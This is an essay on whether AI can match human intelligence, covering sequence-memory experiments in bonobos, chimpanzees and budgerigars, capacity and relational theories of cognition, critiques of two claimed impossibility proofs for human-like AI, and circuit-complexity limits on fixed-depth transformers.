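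Chomsky's argument lends this some support. If a mind's limits come from its structure, a mind with a different structure will probably have different limits, and Chomsky allows that some other intelligence might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we can't solve them. But different limits aren't necessarily wider. Bees navigate better than unaided people and are worse at nearly everything else. A machine could likewise solve problems that baffle us while failing at things we find easy.

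The animal case also gives no example of a mind above ours. People show that a mind can have concepts no rat will ever have, but nothing comparable shows that some concepts are beyond every human. If people with pen and paper can carry out any step-by-step procedure, as Turing-universal systems can, there may be no concepts out of our reach in the way ours are out of a rat's. Experiments on apes' memory for sequences bear on whether people differ from other animals in kind or in capacity.

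Machines could overtake people without any such step. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn extends closure to short-term memory, which holds very little, and to sentences too long or complicated to follow. These are limits of quantity, and a machine with more memory could exceed them using only concepts that people already have. If a machine produced a correct proof a billion pages long, a mathematician could check any page of it, but reading the whole proof at a page a minute, day and night, would take about 1,900 years. She might understand every concept in it, but in practice she would have to rely on that machine, or another one, for the result.

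## Sequence memory in apes: whether more capacity makes a different kind of mind

A machine with a larger memory than ours might only go further with concepts we already have, or it might form concepts that we can't. Experiments on animals are relevant because they compare minds that can hold different amounts of information. People are far better than other animals at learning the order in which things happen, but psychologists disagree about whether other animals have too little of something that people have or lack it altogether. Human level here means learning the sequences, rules and analogies that people pick up with little practice.

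### Blue then yellow

In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) showed four bonobos two colours in a row on a screen. Each colour was either blue or yellow and lasted one second, with a 0.3-second pause between them. For two of the bonobos, touching the left-hand button earned food after blue then yellow, and touching the right-hand button earned food after any other sequence. The other two had the colours swapped. The left-hand sequence came up in half the trials, so guessing would be right about half the time.

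After 2,370 trials on average, the bonobos were still performing close to chance. Kanzi, known for his language training, was right on about 63% of trials over the whole test, but no bonobo came close to 80% on any sequence. Five students, told only to collect happy faces and avoid sad ones, averaged 79% after about 22 trials.

Apes had been a gap in the evidence. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, had collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, none of them apes. They included only stimuli that the animals could easily tell apart and tasks that the animals could master with single stimuli. Rats, for example, can learn to tell one stimulus from another in 10 to 50 trials, but may need thousands to tell two sequences apart. A few of the tasks also had results for people:

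| Animals | Animals' accuracy | Trials per sequence | People's accuracy | Trials per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons (coloured lights) | 85% | 1,000 | over 95% | 25 |
| Macaques (tones) | 70% | 400 | 90% | 30 |
| Bengalese and zebra finches (song syllables) | 80–90% | 300–800 | 90–98% | 6–8 |

In the macaque experiment, the experimenters helped the human participants by telling them to listen for falling pitch. More training improved the animals' performance, but Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant differences between species in how fast they learned.

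### Fading traces

Ghirlanda and colleagues explain the animals' errors by supposing that animals keep no record of order. Each stimulus leaves a trace in memory, which strengthens while the stimulus is present and fades once it has gone. If m is the strength of the trace, on a scale from 0 to 1, it changes at these rates:

- r_up × (1 − m) while the stimulus is present
- −r_down × m while it is absent

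Here r_up and r_down are constants. Suppose that in one second a stimulus closes half the gap between its trace and 1, and that a trace loses three quarters of its strength for every second its stimulus is absent. After a second of A, the trace of A is 0.5. After a further second of B, the trace of A has fallen to 0.125 and the trace of B has reached 0.5. The four possible sequences end like this:

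| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last column gives the straight-line distance between two sequences plotted on a graph whose axes are the traces of A and B. The smaller the distance, the harder it should be to tell the sequences apart. An animal trained to respond to AB should therefore confuse it most with BB, less with BA and least with AA, and experiments on pigeons and dogs found this order. An animal that remembered exactly what came first and second should instead find BA the easiest to rule out, because BA differs from AB in both positions, while BB and AA differ from it in only one.

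How long each stimulus lasts also affects accuracy, which it shouldn't if animals record order exactly. In one experiment, guessing would have given 16% accuracy. Pigeons reached about 50% after some 7,000 trials when both stimuli lasted equally long, but only about 25% after some 9,000 trials when the first lasted eight times as long as the second.

The model can also explain behaviour that looks like a failure to follow a rule. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, discuss zebra finches that learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. The finches then responded to ABAB but largely ignored ABBA, although a bird that had learned the rule "the first and last sounds match" should respond to ABBA. In the model, the trace of the first sound has mostly gone by the end of the fourth, so ABBA resembles BBA, which the birds had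 learned to ignore, and ABAB resembles BAB, which they had learned to respond to.

Lind and Jon-And suggest that remembering exact sequences may do most animals more harm than good. An animal that can distinguish ten stimuli has ten situations to learn about if it attends only to the latest stimulus. If it tracks the exact order of the last three, it has a thousand, and a short-lived animal may never meet most of them often enough to learn what to do.

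The model's average error over 68 sets of results was 5.9%, which is less impressive because Ghirlanda and colleagues chose the rates to suit each experiment. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026) also point out in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* that nobody had compared the model's fit with that of rival explanations within each species.

The bonobos' results did not directly support the model. In another test, Lind and colleagues showed two of the bonobos pairs of pictures for varying lengths of time, expecting longer displays to leave stronger memory traces, but display time did not clearly affect which picture the bonobos chose. Traces also seem to fade too slowly to explain why the bonobos failed with blue and yellow, because the first colour had been gone for only 1.3 seconds when the buttons appeared. When the same two bonobos had to remember a single colour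 for two seconds, they were right on just over 70% of trials, and their accuracy fell to about chance only at ten seconds.

Budgerigars may be an exception to this account. Spierings and ten Cate trained them to distinguish sound sequences of the form XYX from those of the form XXY, and five out of six birds could then do it with new sounds. Ghirlanda and colleagues left the test with new sounds out of their analysis. Lind and Jon-And argue that this test is inconclusive because the birds earned rewards during it and so could have been learning the new sequences as they went. Watanabe and Tsuji, however, say the birds did better than chance from the first presentation.

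Watanabe and Tsuji tried the same thing with pictures. Two of their four budgerigars failed the basic training despite more than 10,000 trials, and the only bird to finish the experiment could not apply what it had learned to new pictures. Eight of ten students learned the task, in an average of 28.5 trials, and transferred it perfectly. Budgerigars learn new calls throughout their lives, and they may have a special ability with sequences of sounds.

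### Whether the animals knew what the test was about

An animal that responds in the same way to blue–yellow and yellow–blue may remember the order without realising that it matters. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, tried to make it obvious that order mattered. An experimenter dropped two things, one after the other, into an opaque tube. Each was either a ball of paper towel or a piece of good food. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and the food stayed within reach. If the food went in first, it fell through into a box and was lost. The animal then chose between the tube and some less attractive food. In a second version, the good food came from a separate box, so the order still predicted the reward but had no physical connection with it.

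People also took the test, with tokens in place of food. Over 12 trials, adults were right 81% of the time in the causal version and 69% in the arbitrary one. Children aged 3 to 11 scored 78% and 52%. The causal version helped children from 4 to 10, but 3-year-olds scored close to chance in both versions, and 11-year-olds did about equally well in both. Three chimpanzees completed 300 causal trials without passing, though one of them, Masindi, passed after 324. No chimpanzee completed the arbitrary version, so the experiment can't show that the causal one helped them. The monkeys did not get past the training.

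Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, replied that one success after 324 trials was further evidence of how hard animals find sequences, and that fading memory traces might explain even that success. Reindl and colleagues accept that a large gap remains, but think that earlier experiments exaggerated it. The children's scores support the claim of exaggeration. Human children presumably have whatever memory for order people inherit, yet they scored little better than chance in the arbitrary version, so failing such a test, at least over a few trials, does not show that the ability is missing.

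### The capacity theory

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) think that people simply have more information capacity than other primates. They define this as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They argue that genetic changes increased this capacity throughout the human mind, and that we don't need a special faculty for language or social reasoning to explain human intelligence.

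The theory makes three predictions. Other species should have some success at abilities thought to be unique to humans. They should do measurably worse than people on simple tests of learning and memory. And a small increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new kind of ability.

Their example of a new kind of ability is recognising the pattern in ABAB. A learner with room for only two or three items can hold AB or ABA, neither of which contains a repeated pair. A learner with room for four can notice that AB occurs twice and replace the list with the rule "repeat AB", which also covers ABABAB and longer repetitions. For very short sequences, stating a rule takes at least as much room as listing the items. Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrated this with a computer model that compares each sequence with the shortest program that can produce it. Programs shorter than the sequence appeared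 only once the model could hold more than four or five items, so a learner with less memory could do little but memorise.

However, a learner that can hold only one item in memory could still produce ABABAB indefinitely if long experience had taught it that B follows A and A follows B. Long training can therefore make up for a small memory with some patterns but not others. To see that CDDC has the same form as ABBA, the learner has to compare the items within each sequence, and if C and D are new, it has no past experience of what follows them.

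Cantlon and Piantadosi cite many measured differences in support of the second prediction. In one task, subjects pick the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while children aged three to five averaged 203 and six-year-olds 96. A bonobo trained to use a keyboard of symbols could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the same request with the two drinks reversed. It struggled with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has an extra object to keep in mind.

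They also cite a theorem in which a difference in the amount of memory makes a difference in kind. If a computer's working memory is less than log(log n) for an input of length n, it can recognise only regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can check. Such a machine can check for some As followed by some Bs, but not whether the numbers of As and Bs are equal, because the count can grow without limit. However, the theorem is about how memory grows with the length of the input, and chimpanzees and people both have finite memories. People also soon lose track of nested clauses, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

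### The relational theory

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, reject Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. They agree that animals learn about relations they can perceive, but argue that only people can treat a relation as a structure with roles that very different things can fill. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

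A common test of this ability shows an animal a pair such as AA and rewards it for choosing BB over CD. If the first pair is EF, the right choice is GH over JJ. Orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more items. Penn and colleagues argue that passing doesn't require a concept of sameness, because the animal can match the displays by how varied they look.

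Entropy is one measure of variety. A display of 16 identical icons has an entropy of zero, and a display of 16 different icons has an entropy of 4 bits. Two icons have an entropy of zero if they match and only 1 bit if they differ, so an animal that judges by variety should find small displays much harder. Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, then cut the number of icons in the sample to two. The people were hardly affected. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched but fell to chance when they differed, as expected if they were judging by entropy.

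A simple version of the capacity theory does not easily explain this result, because two icons are less to remember than 16. It does not easily explain the bonobos' failure with blue and yellow either, since baboons can remember sequences of three or four locations. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that comparing two pairs involves four items however small the displays are, and that an animal that cannot hold four in memory has to use a cruder method.

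If so, the two theories are hard to separate, because comparing two relations takes about as many items as animals can manage under the capacity theory. That theory predicts that animals will do better if something lets them treat a relation as a single item. Chimpanzees trained with tokens for "same" and "different" do learn such comparisons more easily. But under the relational theory, a token might be another shortcut, since it turns a relation into something the animal can see.

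Neither theory easily explains the budgerigar results. An increase in general capacity should help with pictures as well as sounds. Applying a pattern to new sounds seems to require more than the relational theory allows, unless the birds were only listening for an immediate repetition, which XXY has and XYX lacks. There is strong evidence that people learn sequences and relations much faster than other animals, but not for any one explanation of why.

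### Ayumu and the practised students

Chimpanzees have sometimes appeared to have better memories than people. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, he was right on roughly 80% of trials, about twice the success rate of students who took the same test.

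But the comparison was between a trained chimpanzee and untrained students. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that the chimpanzees practised for a year, in four weekly sessions of 50 trials each, or about 10,000 trials in all. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave practice at the task to two people, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students who did substantially better than Ayumu.

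The task is also a poor test of memory for sequences. As Lind and colleagues point out, the numerals all appear at once. A chimpanzee that already knows their order needs to remember only where each one was.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) applies the same caution to AI, arguing that researchers who give psychological tests to AI systems must avoid overstating or understating how similar those systems are to people and animals. A poorly suited test can hide an ability, as the arbitrary version of the tube test may have done with children, or suggest one that isn't there, as tests of sameness may have done with baboons.

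Both mistakes are easy to make with language models. A model asked to count the letters in a word receives tokens instead of letters, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it can't count. A correct answer to a famous puzzle may come from text about that puzzle in the training data. A fairer test would give people and machines comparable practice and instructions, present the task in a form that suits each, and then change the details to see whether they can still do it.

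### If the theories applied to machines

Fading memory traces are the easiest of these limits for a machine to avoid. Lind and colleagues note that an AI system can remember sequences exactly, for example by storing every move in a chess game. Computers could do this long before anyone thought they were close to human level. So even if poor memory for sequences holds other apes back, a good memory for sequences is not enough to make a mind like ours.

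If the capacity theory applied to machines, a larger version of a design might do things that no smaller version could learn, so failure at one size would be weak evidence that the design itself was limited. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite neural networks that make no progress on certain tasks until they have billions of parameters, though they acknowledge that the role of capacity in machine learning is debated. Limited capacity would also stop a system from learning any pattern whose items it could not hold. But the number of parameters is at best a rough counterpart of what Cantlon and Piantadosi mean by capacity, which is how much a system can store and combine in a given time.

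If the relational theory applied, some systems given only more memory would still judge by resemblance and fail at analogies between things with little in common on the surface. This limit would apply only to designs that can't represent roles. Penn and colleagues describe the human ability as an approximation to a physical symbol system, a term from early AI research for a system that builds structures out of symbols and manipulates them by rules, with ordinary computers as the standard example. They also suggest that neural networks with some symbolic features could help explain how brains produce this ability.

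Both theories are about how human minds came to differ from those of other animals, so their evidence comes mainly from experiments with animals and children. Cantlon and Piantadosi also propose using machines to test the link between capacity and rule learning, and their model of ABAB and similar patterns is an idealised version of such a test. Machines have an advantage as subjects because a researcher can build two networks that differ only in how much they can hold, while a chimpanzee and a person differ in many other ways too.

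Ordinary language models would be poor subjects, however, because they learn from text written by people who already use rules and analogies. A model might complete "bird is to nest as dog is to" correctly because the phrase was in its training data. To find out whether capacity or a way of representing relations makes the difference, researchers would have to train networks of each kind on the same data and test them on relations absent from it.

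## Two claimed proofs that human-like AI cannot be built

Two works try to establish by argument that human-like AI cannot be built. Experiments on animals can't establish this, because they can only suggest limits on one kind of mind. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI from examples of human behaviour in a practical amount of time. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) argues that no computer can match human intelligence because mathematics can't model anything as complex as the mind. Both claims are far broader than theorems about one network design, such as the transformer.

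### Intractable problems and reductions

One way to split a heap of coins into two piles of equal value is to try every possible selection of coins for the first pile. Each coin is either in that pile or not, so n coins allow 2ⁿ selections. For 60 coins that is about 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a million selections a second would need more than 36,000 years to check them all. Every extra coin doubles the time. This rapid growth is the combinatorial explosion that worried Lighthill.

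Computer scientists call a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A problem is intractable if no tractable method solves every case. Splitting coins is NP-hard, which means that a tractable method for it would provide tractable methods for a huge family of other problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Most computer scientists assume that none does, which is known as the P ≠ NP assumption.

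Researchers usually show that a new problem is hard by a reduction from an old one. For example, anyone who could quickly pay any exact amount from any heap of coins could also split heaps into two piles of equal value, by paying out half the total. So if splitting is intractable, exact payment is too. This reasoning works only if the payment method can handle every heap that can occur in the splitting problem.

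### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like people exists and Ingenia only has to find one.

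In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might display in situation s. D is the distribution that the examples come from. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is this: given a number K and a way of drawing samples from D, find a program A, at most K symbols long, for which

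Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that, in a situation drawn at random, the program does something a person might do. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, this probability is 1%. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which the program must beat chance.

Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) must be non-negligible, which means that for large n they are at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. The margin can therefore shrink as situations get longer, but not exponentially fast.

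K is the memory available for storing the program, and Ingenia can raise it by buying more memory. The proof also allows every candidate program to be fast, so the difficulty is finding the right program, not running it.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof starts from a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides a number k and samples that each pair a string of n binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. It also guarantees that one of two things is true:

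- Some fast program of size at most k always predicts the single digit correctly.
- No program of size at most k, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case holds. If n is 10,000 and c is one half, the margin in the second case is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so the choice is practically between perfect prediction and tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable even though the two cases are so different. Ciphers give some idea why. A short program with the right key can decode a message perfectly, yet the message looks like noise to anyone without the key.

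Now suppose Ingenia has a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. Someone facing Perfect-vs-Chance could use it like this:

1. Give the method the samples, treating each string as a situation and each single digit as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is one half.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times, because the method may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program. If the method works one time in a hundred, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%.
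4. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats one half, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that is better than chance. If none exists, no run can, because no program of the permitted size is better than chance. Each step is tractable, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably. Hirahara's result rules that out, assuming a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP that covers methods using random choices, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

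### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

The process that produces any AI a company releases finishes in a practical amount of time, so by the theorem it can't have solved AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one general capacity such as language or reasoning, and they call such systems decoys. They argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would also be a tractable way to make the whole.

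They expect an AI's apparent likeness to people to disappear under strict testing, and they cite studies in which it did. If an AI seems very human-like, they write, "you are not testing it critically enough". But failing a strict test is weak evidence for the theorem, since an unfinished system would fail too. The evidence would be stronger if the data or computing power needed for a given accuracy grew exponentially as situations became more complex.

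Their advice to cognitive scientists is easier to accept, and would be reasonable even if the theorem had no bearing on AI. They reject what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, so a machine that matches people's answers needn't reach them as people do. They would rather use computer science to check theories. For example, a theory needs revision if it implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem. They also warn against replacing the participants in psychology experiments with AI systems.

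"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" says its theorem covers both human-like and human-level AI, but its formal problem, AI-by-Learning, requires behaviour that people might display. A chess program that plays moves no person would consider fails that requirement, however often it wins. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so AI-by-Learning doesn't describe how it learned. Even if the proof were sound, it would not rule out reaching human level that way.

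### Human behaviour or any data at all

The computer scientist Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses D for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction they let it be any distribution that a program can sample quickly. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and the reduction would then fail at its first step.

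The proof does work if AI-by-Learning requires a method that can learn from every such distribution, but then the problem is no longer about people. The theorem then shows that some rules are easy to follow but intractable to learn from examples, which, as Guerzhoy notes, researchers have broadly known since the 1980s.

To show that something is wrong with the proof, he applies it to photographs instead of human behaviour. The proof does not depend on what the situations and behaviours are, so it would also show that no tractable method can learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

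The token-guessing experiment described earlier is closer to human behaviour. The situation is a stretch of web text, and the behaviour is the token its writer produced next. GPT-3 chooses from about 50,000 tokens and was right 56% of the time. Even if 500 tokens would have been acceptable at each point, blind guessing would have produced one of them only 1% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that web text is a small part of human behaviour. They could also reply that their theorem concerns what happens as situations get longer and longer, but it gives no length at which learning should start to fail, and language models usually predict better when they have more of the preceding text.

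Coins show how a problem can be intractable and yet easy in the cases that come up. Instead of trying every selection, go through the heap one coin at a time and keep a list of the totals you can make. For coins worth 2, 3, 5 and 6, the list begins like this:

| Coins considered so far | Totals you can make |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 |

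The heap is worth 16, so each pile in an equal split must be worth 8. That total is already on the list, so a split exists, with 3 and 5 in one pile and 2 and 6 in the other. The first three coins allow eight selections but only seven totals, because 2 + 3 equals the 5 coin. Selections with the same total become very common in larger heaps. Sixty coins worth at most 100 each can make at most 6,001 totals, so the method needs at most about 360,000 additions, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

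If the coins had values twenty digits long, few selections would have the same total, and the list could grow to about 10¹⁸ entries. The problem is NP-hard because it includes heaps like these, which shops never have. Guerzhoy makes the same point with a well-known logic puzzle, which is NP-hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two statements.

He doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn. It might resemble the twenty-digit coins, and nobody has proved otherwise. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human abilities. That is too sweeping, because modern encryption relies on some problems being hard in practice. But cryptographers deliberately choose cases they believe to be hard, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to resist learning.

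Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The original paper already contained one possible defence, since it restricts the proof to data that a program can generate in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has also treated this restriction as significant. Guerzhoy answers that it excludes very little, because a program can quickly generate endless gibberish that no person would produce.

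According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Any fact that narrows down what human minds are like would be such an assumption, and some of these facts might make the learning problem tractable. Van Rooij and Guest still maintain, in advice to psychologists, that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale.

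### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. Without one, nobody can show that the hard cases of some other problem occur in human behaviour.

A possible way round this is to find human behaviour that is certainly hard to learn. People can follow procedures that cryptographers design to be practically impossible to reverse, but their working memory is small, so they would do it on paper. Guerzhoy points out that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and that the problem may become unnatural if they don't. Nobody, human or machine, can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key that the sender uses only once, and we learn nothing interesting about AI from that. He adds that most complicated procedures people follow probably already exist as computer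 code, which could be in the training data.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in preferences that lead a learning method to try some rules before others. For example, a learner might have to predict whether a light is on from the positions of 20 switches, which have 1,048,576 possible settings. If any rule might connect the settings to the light, seeing what the light does at a thousand settings reveals nothing about the rest. But a learner that assumes a single switch controls the light, with either "up" or "down" meaning on, has only 40 rules to consider, and each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones. Ten examples will usually be enough to find the right rule, provided the assumption is true.

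The network that learned to label ImageNet had such a helpful bias, because its design suited the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy presents biases as an obstacle to repairing the proof, not as an error in it. He also accepts that people may never find biases good enough to produce human-level AI, though he knows of no proof that they can't.

### Children and evolution

Human beings became human-like with finite resources, so any argument that implies this is impossible must be mistaken. The Ingenia Theorem doesn't rule out adult human minds, because van Rooij and colleagues allow that human thinking may be entirely tractable. It doesn't strictly rule out the evolution of human minds either, because evolution didn't have to match samples of human behaviour, and whatever minds it happened to produce became the standard for being human-like.

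Children are a harder case for the theorem, which is supposed to cover every learning method, including the one in a newborn's brain. After a few years of watching and listening to other people, a child is far better than chance at behaving appropriately. A defender could answer that newborns inherit much of the program, and that engineers don't know what the inherited part is. This is plausible, but it implies that human behaviour can be learned from the right starting point. Engineers would then have to find such a starting point, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that is.

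*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to evolution. Suppose that P ≠ NP would make it intractable to produce organisms with human-level language. A physical process on Earth produced them anyway, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps on one planet among a vast number. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP.

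A simpler answer, which fits his earlier reply, is that P ≠ NP is true and producing human-level language isn't one of the hard cases. Even so, a process can be tractable in the technical sense and still need far more resources than any laboratory has, as evolution did when it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program for human thought exists and deny that anyone can find it in time. Landgrebe and Smith deny that there is such a program to find. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher, examines their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* In outline, it goes like this:

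1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Mathematics cannot model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
3. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a model of that kind.
4. So nobody can build such a machine.

A complex system, as they use the term, has interacting parts, and its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history. Averaging over time also loses information about the system. You can learn how a die behaves by rolling it many times, because every roll is like the others, but a conversation changes the people who take part, so earlier conversations are an imperfect guide to the next. They conclude that no distribution could supply adequate training samples for language. Van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia such a distribution for the sake of argument.

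Rapaport thinks the second step claims more than the book shows. The book says that complex systems don't suit "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open that someone might invent a new type. Rapaport also finds signs that Landgrebe and Smith overlooked existing possibilities. They list three kinds of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more, including one that AI researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for some 40 years.

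He adds that their definition of a complex system almost guarantees the second step, and that the specialists they cite think such systems can be understood. If the definition does guarantee the second step, the first becomes the doubtful one, because someone would have to show that the brain is complex in this special sense and not just very complicated.

Pointing to mathematics that doesn't exist yet is a weak reply on its own, because it shows only that the case against AI is incomplete. Rapaport has a better objection to the third step, and it requires no new mathematics. He distinguishes simulating a system (giving the same outputs for the same inputs) from emulating it (also going through the same internal steps). Landgrebe and Smith ask for emulation, but many AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation. And because people's abilities vary, a machine would only have to fall within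 the human range, not match a particular person.

Landgrebe and Smith also set a standard of accuracy that people don't meet. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers are far less reliable than that, and that the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total.

Other complex systems can also be simulated realistically without being predicted accurately. Forecasters' computer models can produce two months of realistic weather, even though forecasters can't say whether it will rain in a particular town two months from now. Similarly, a machine might hold a good conversation without being able to predict what any given person would say. People hold good conversations all the time, though nobody can reliably predict a friend's next sentence.

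According to Rapaport, the book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for artificial general intelligence. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute imitation games falls far short of mastery, but it would be surprising if no statistical model of text could handle conversation.

Landgrebe and Smith's view that brains are intelligent but machines never will be is consistent, because they deny that brains are machines "of any kind". Rapaport replies that this depends on what counts as a machine, and that brains do compute on some broader definitions of computing. Either way, evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of them, so intelligence can arise without anyone being able to predict its behaviour. Similarly, developers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but they don't have to work out in advance what the finished network will do.

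Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a trained network is mathematical, however it was produced, so it can't reproduce something that mathematics can't model. But a network can approximate human conversation without reproducing it exactly. They therefore have to show that, on some stated task, every approximation a computer could run will do worse than people. Evidence for that would be a task on which machines' error rate levelled off above the human rate, whatever developers changed.

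## Transformers of fixed depth and what written-out reasoning adds

Theorems about transformers have weaker conclusions than the two supposed proofs, and their definitions fit real systems more closely. The theorems concern how many steps a transformer can take in sequence before it has to answer. Human level here means carrying out a long procedure as accurately as a person with pen and paper.

### The same layers for every token

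A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list by averaging the earlier lists, giving the most relevant ones the most weight. A small network then transforms each list separately.

GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses each of them once per token, whether that token completes a nursery rhyme or answers a hard sum. A longer input requires more arithmetic in every layer, but the computer can do it for all positions at the same time, so the number of sequential steps doesn't change.

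This makes transformers efficient to train. Older recurrent networks had to finish processing each token before starting the next. A transformer can process a whole passage of training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggest in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any design this parallel will have similar limits.

People who answer at a glance face a similar limit. Neurons take several milliseconds to respond, so an answer within half a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps. But a person can think silently for an hour, while a standard transformer gets more steps only by producing more tokens.

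### Threshold circuits and TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal compared transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes 0s and 1s as input and outputs a 0 or a 1. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Parity, which a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, is in TC0, and so are multiplication and sorting.

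Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, provided its numbers have limited precision. Their proof allows each number a fixed multiple of log₂ n binary digits for an input of n tokens. For 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could take, log₂ n is 11. Numbers of this size can hold a position in the text but not the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything assumed unlimited precision.

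Proofs of this kind replace each operation in a layer with a small equivalent circuit. The averages that attention computes require threshold gates. Stacking these circuits gives a deeper one, but its depth is still fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

In real models, numerical precision doesn't grow with the input at all, which is a tighter restriction. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), fixed precision confines a transformer to AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't compute whether most of their inputs are 1. Researchers usually let precision grow slowly because otherwise they can't use the theory to distinguish between different designs.

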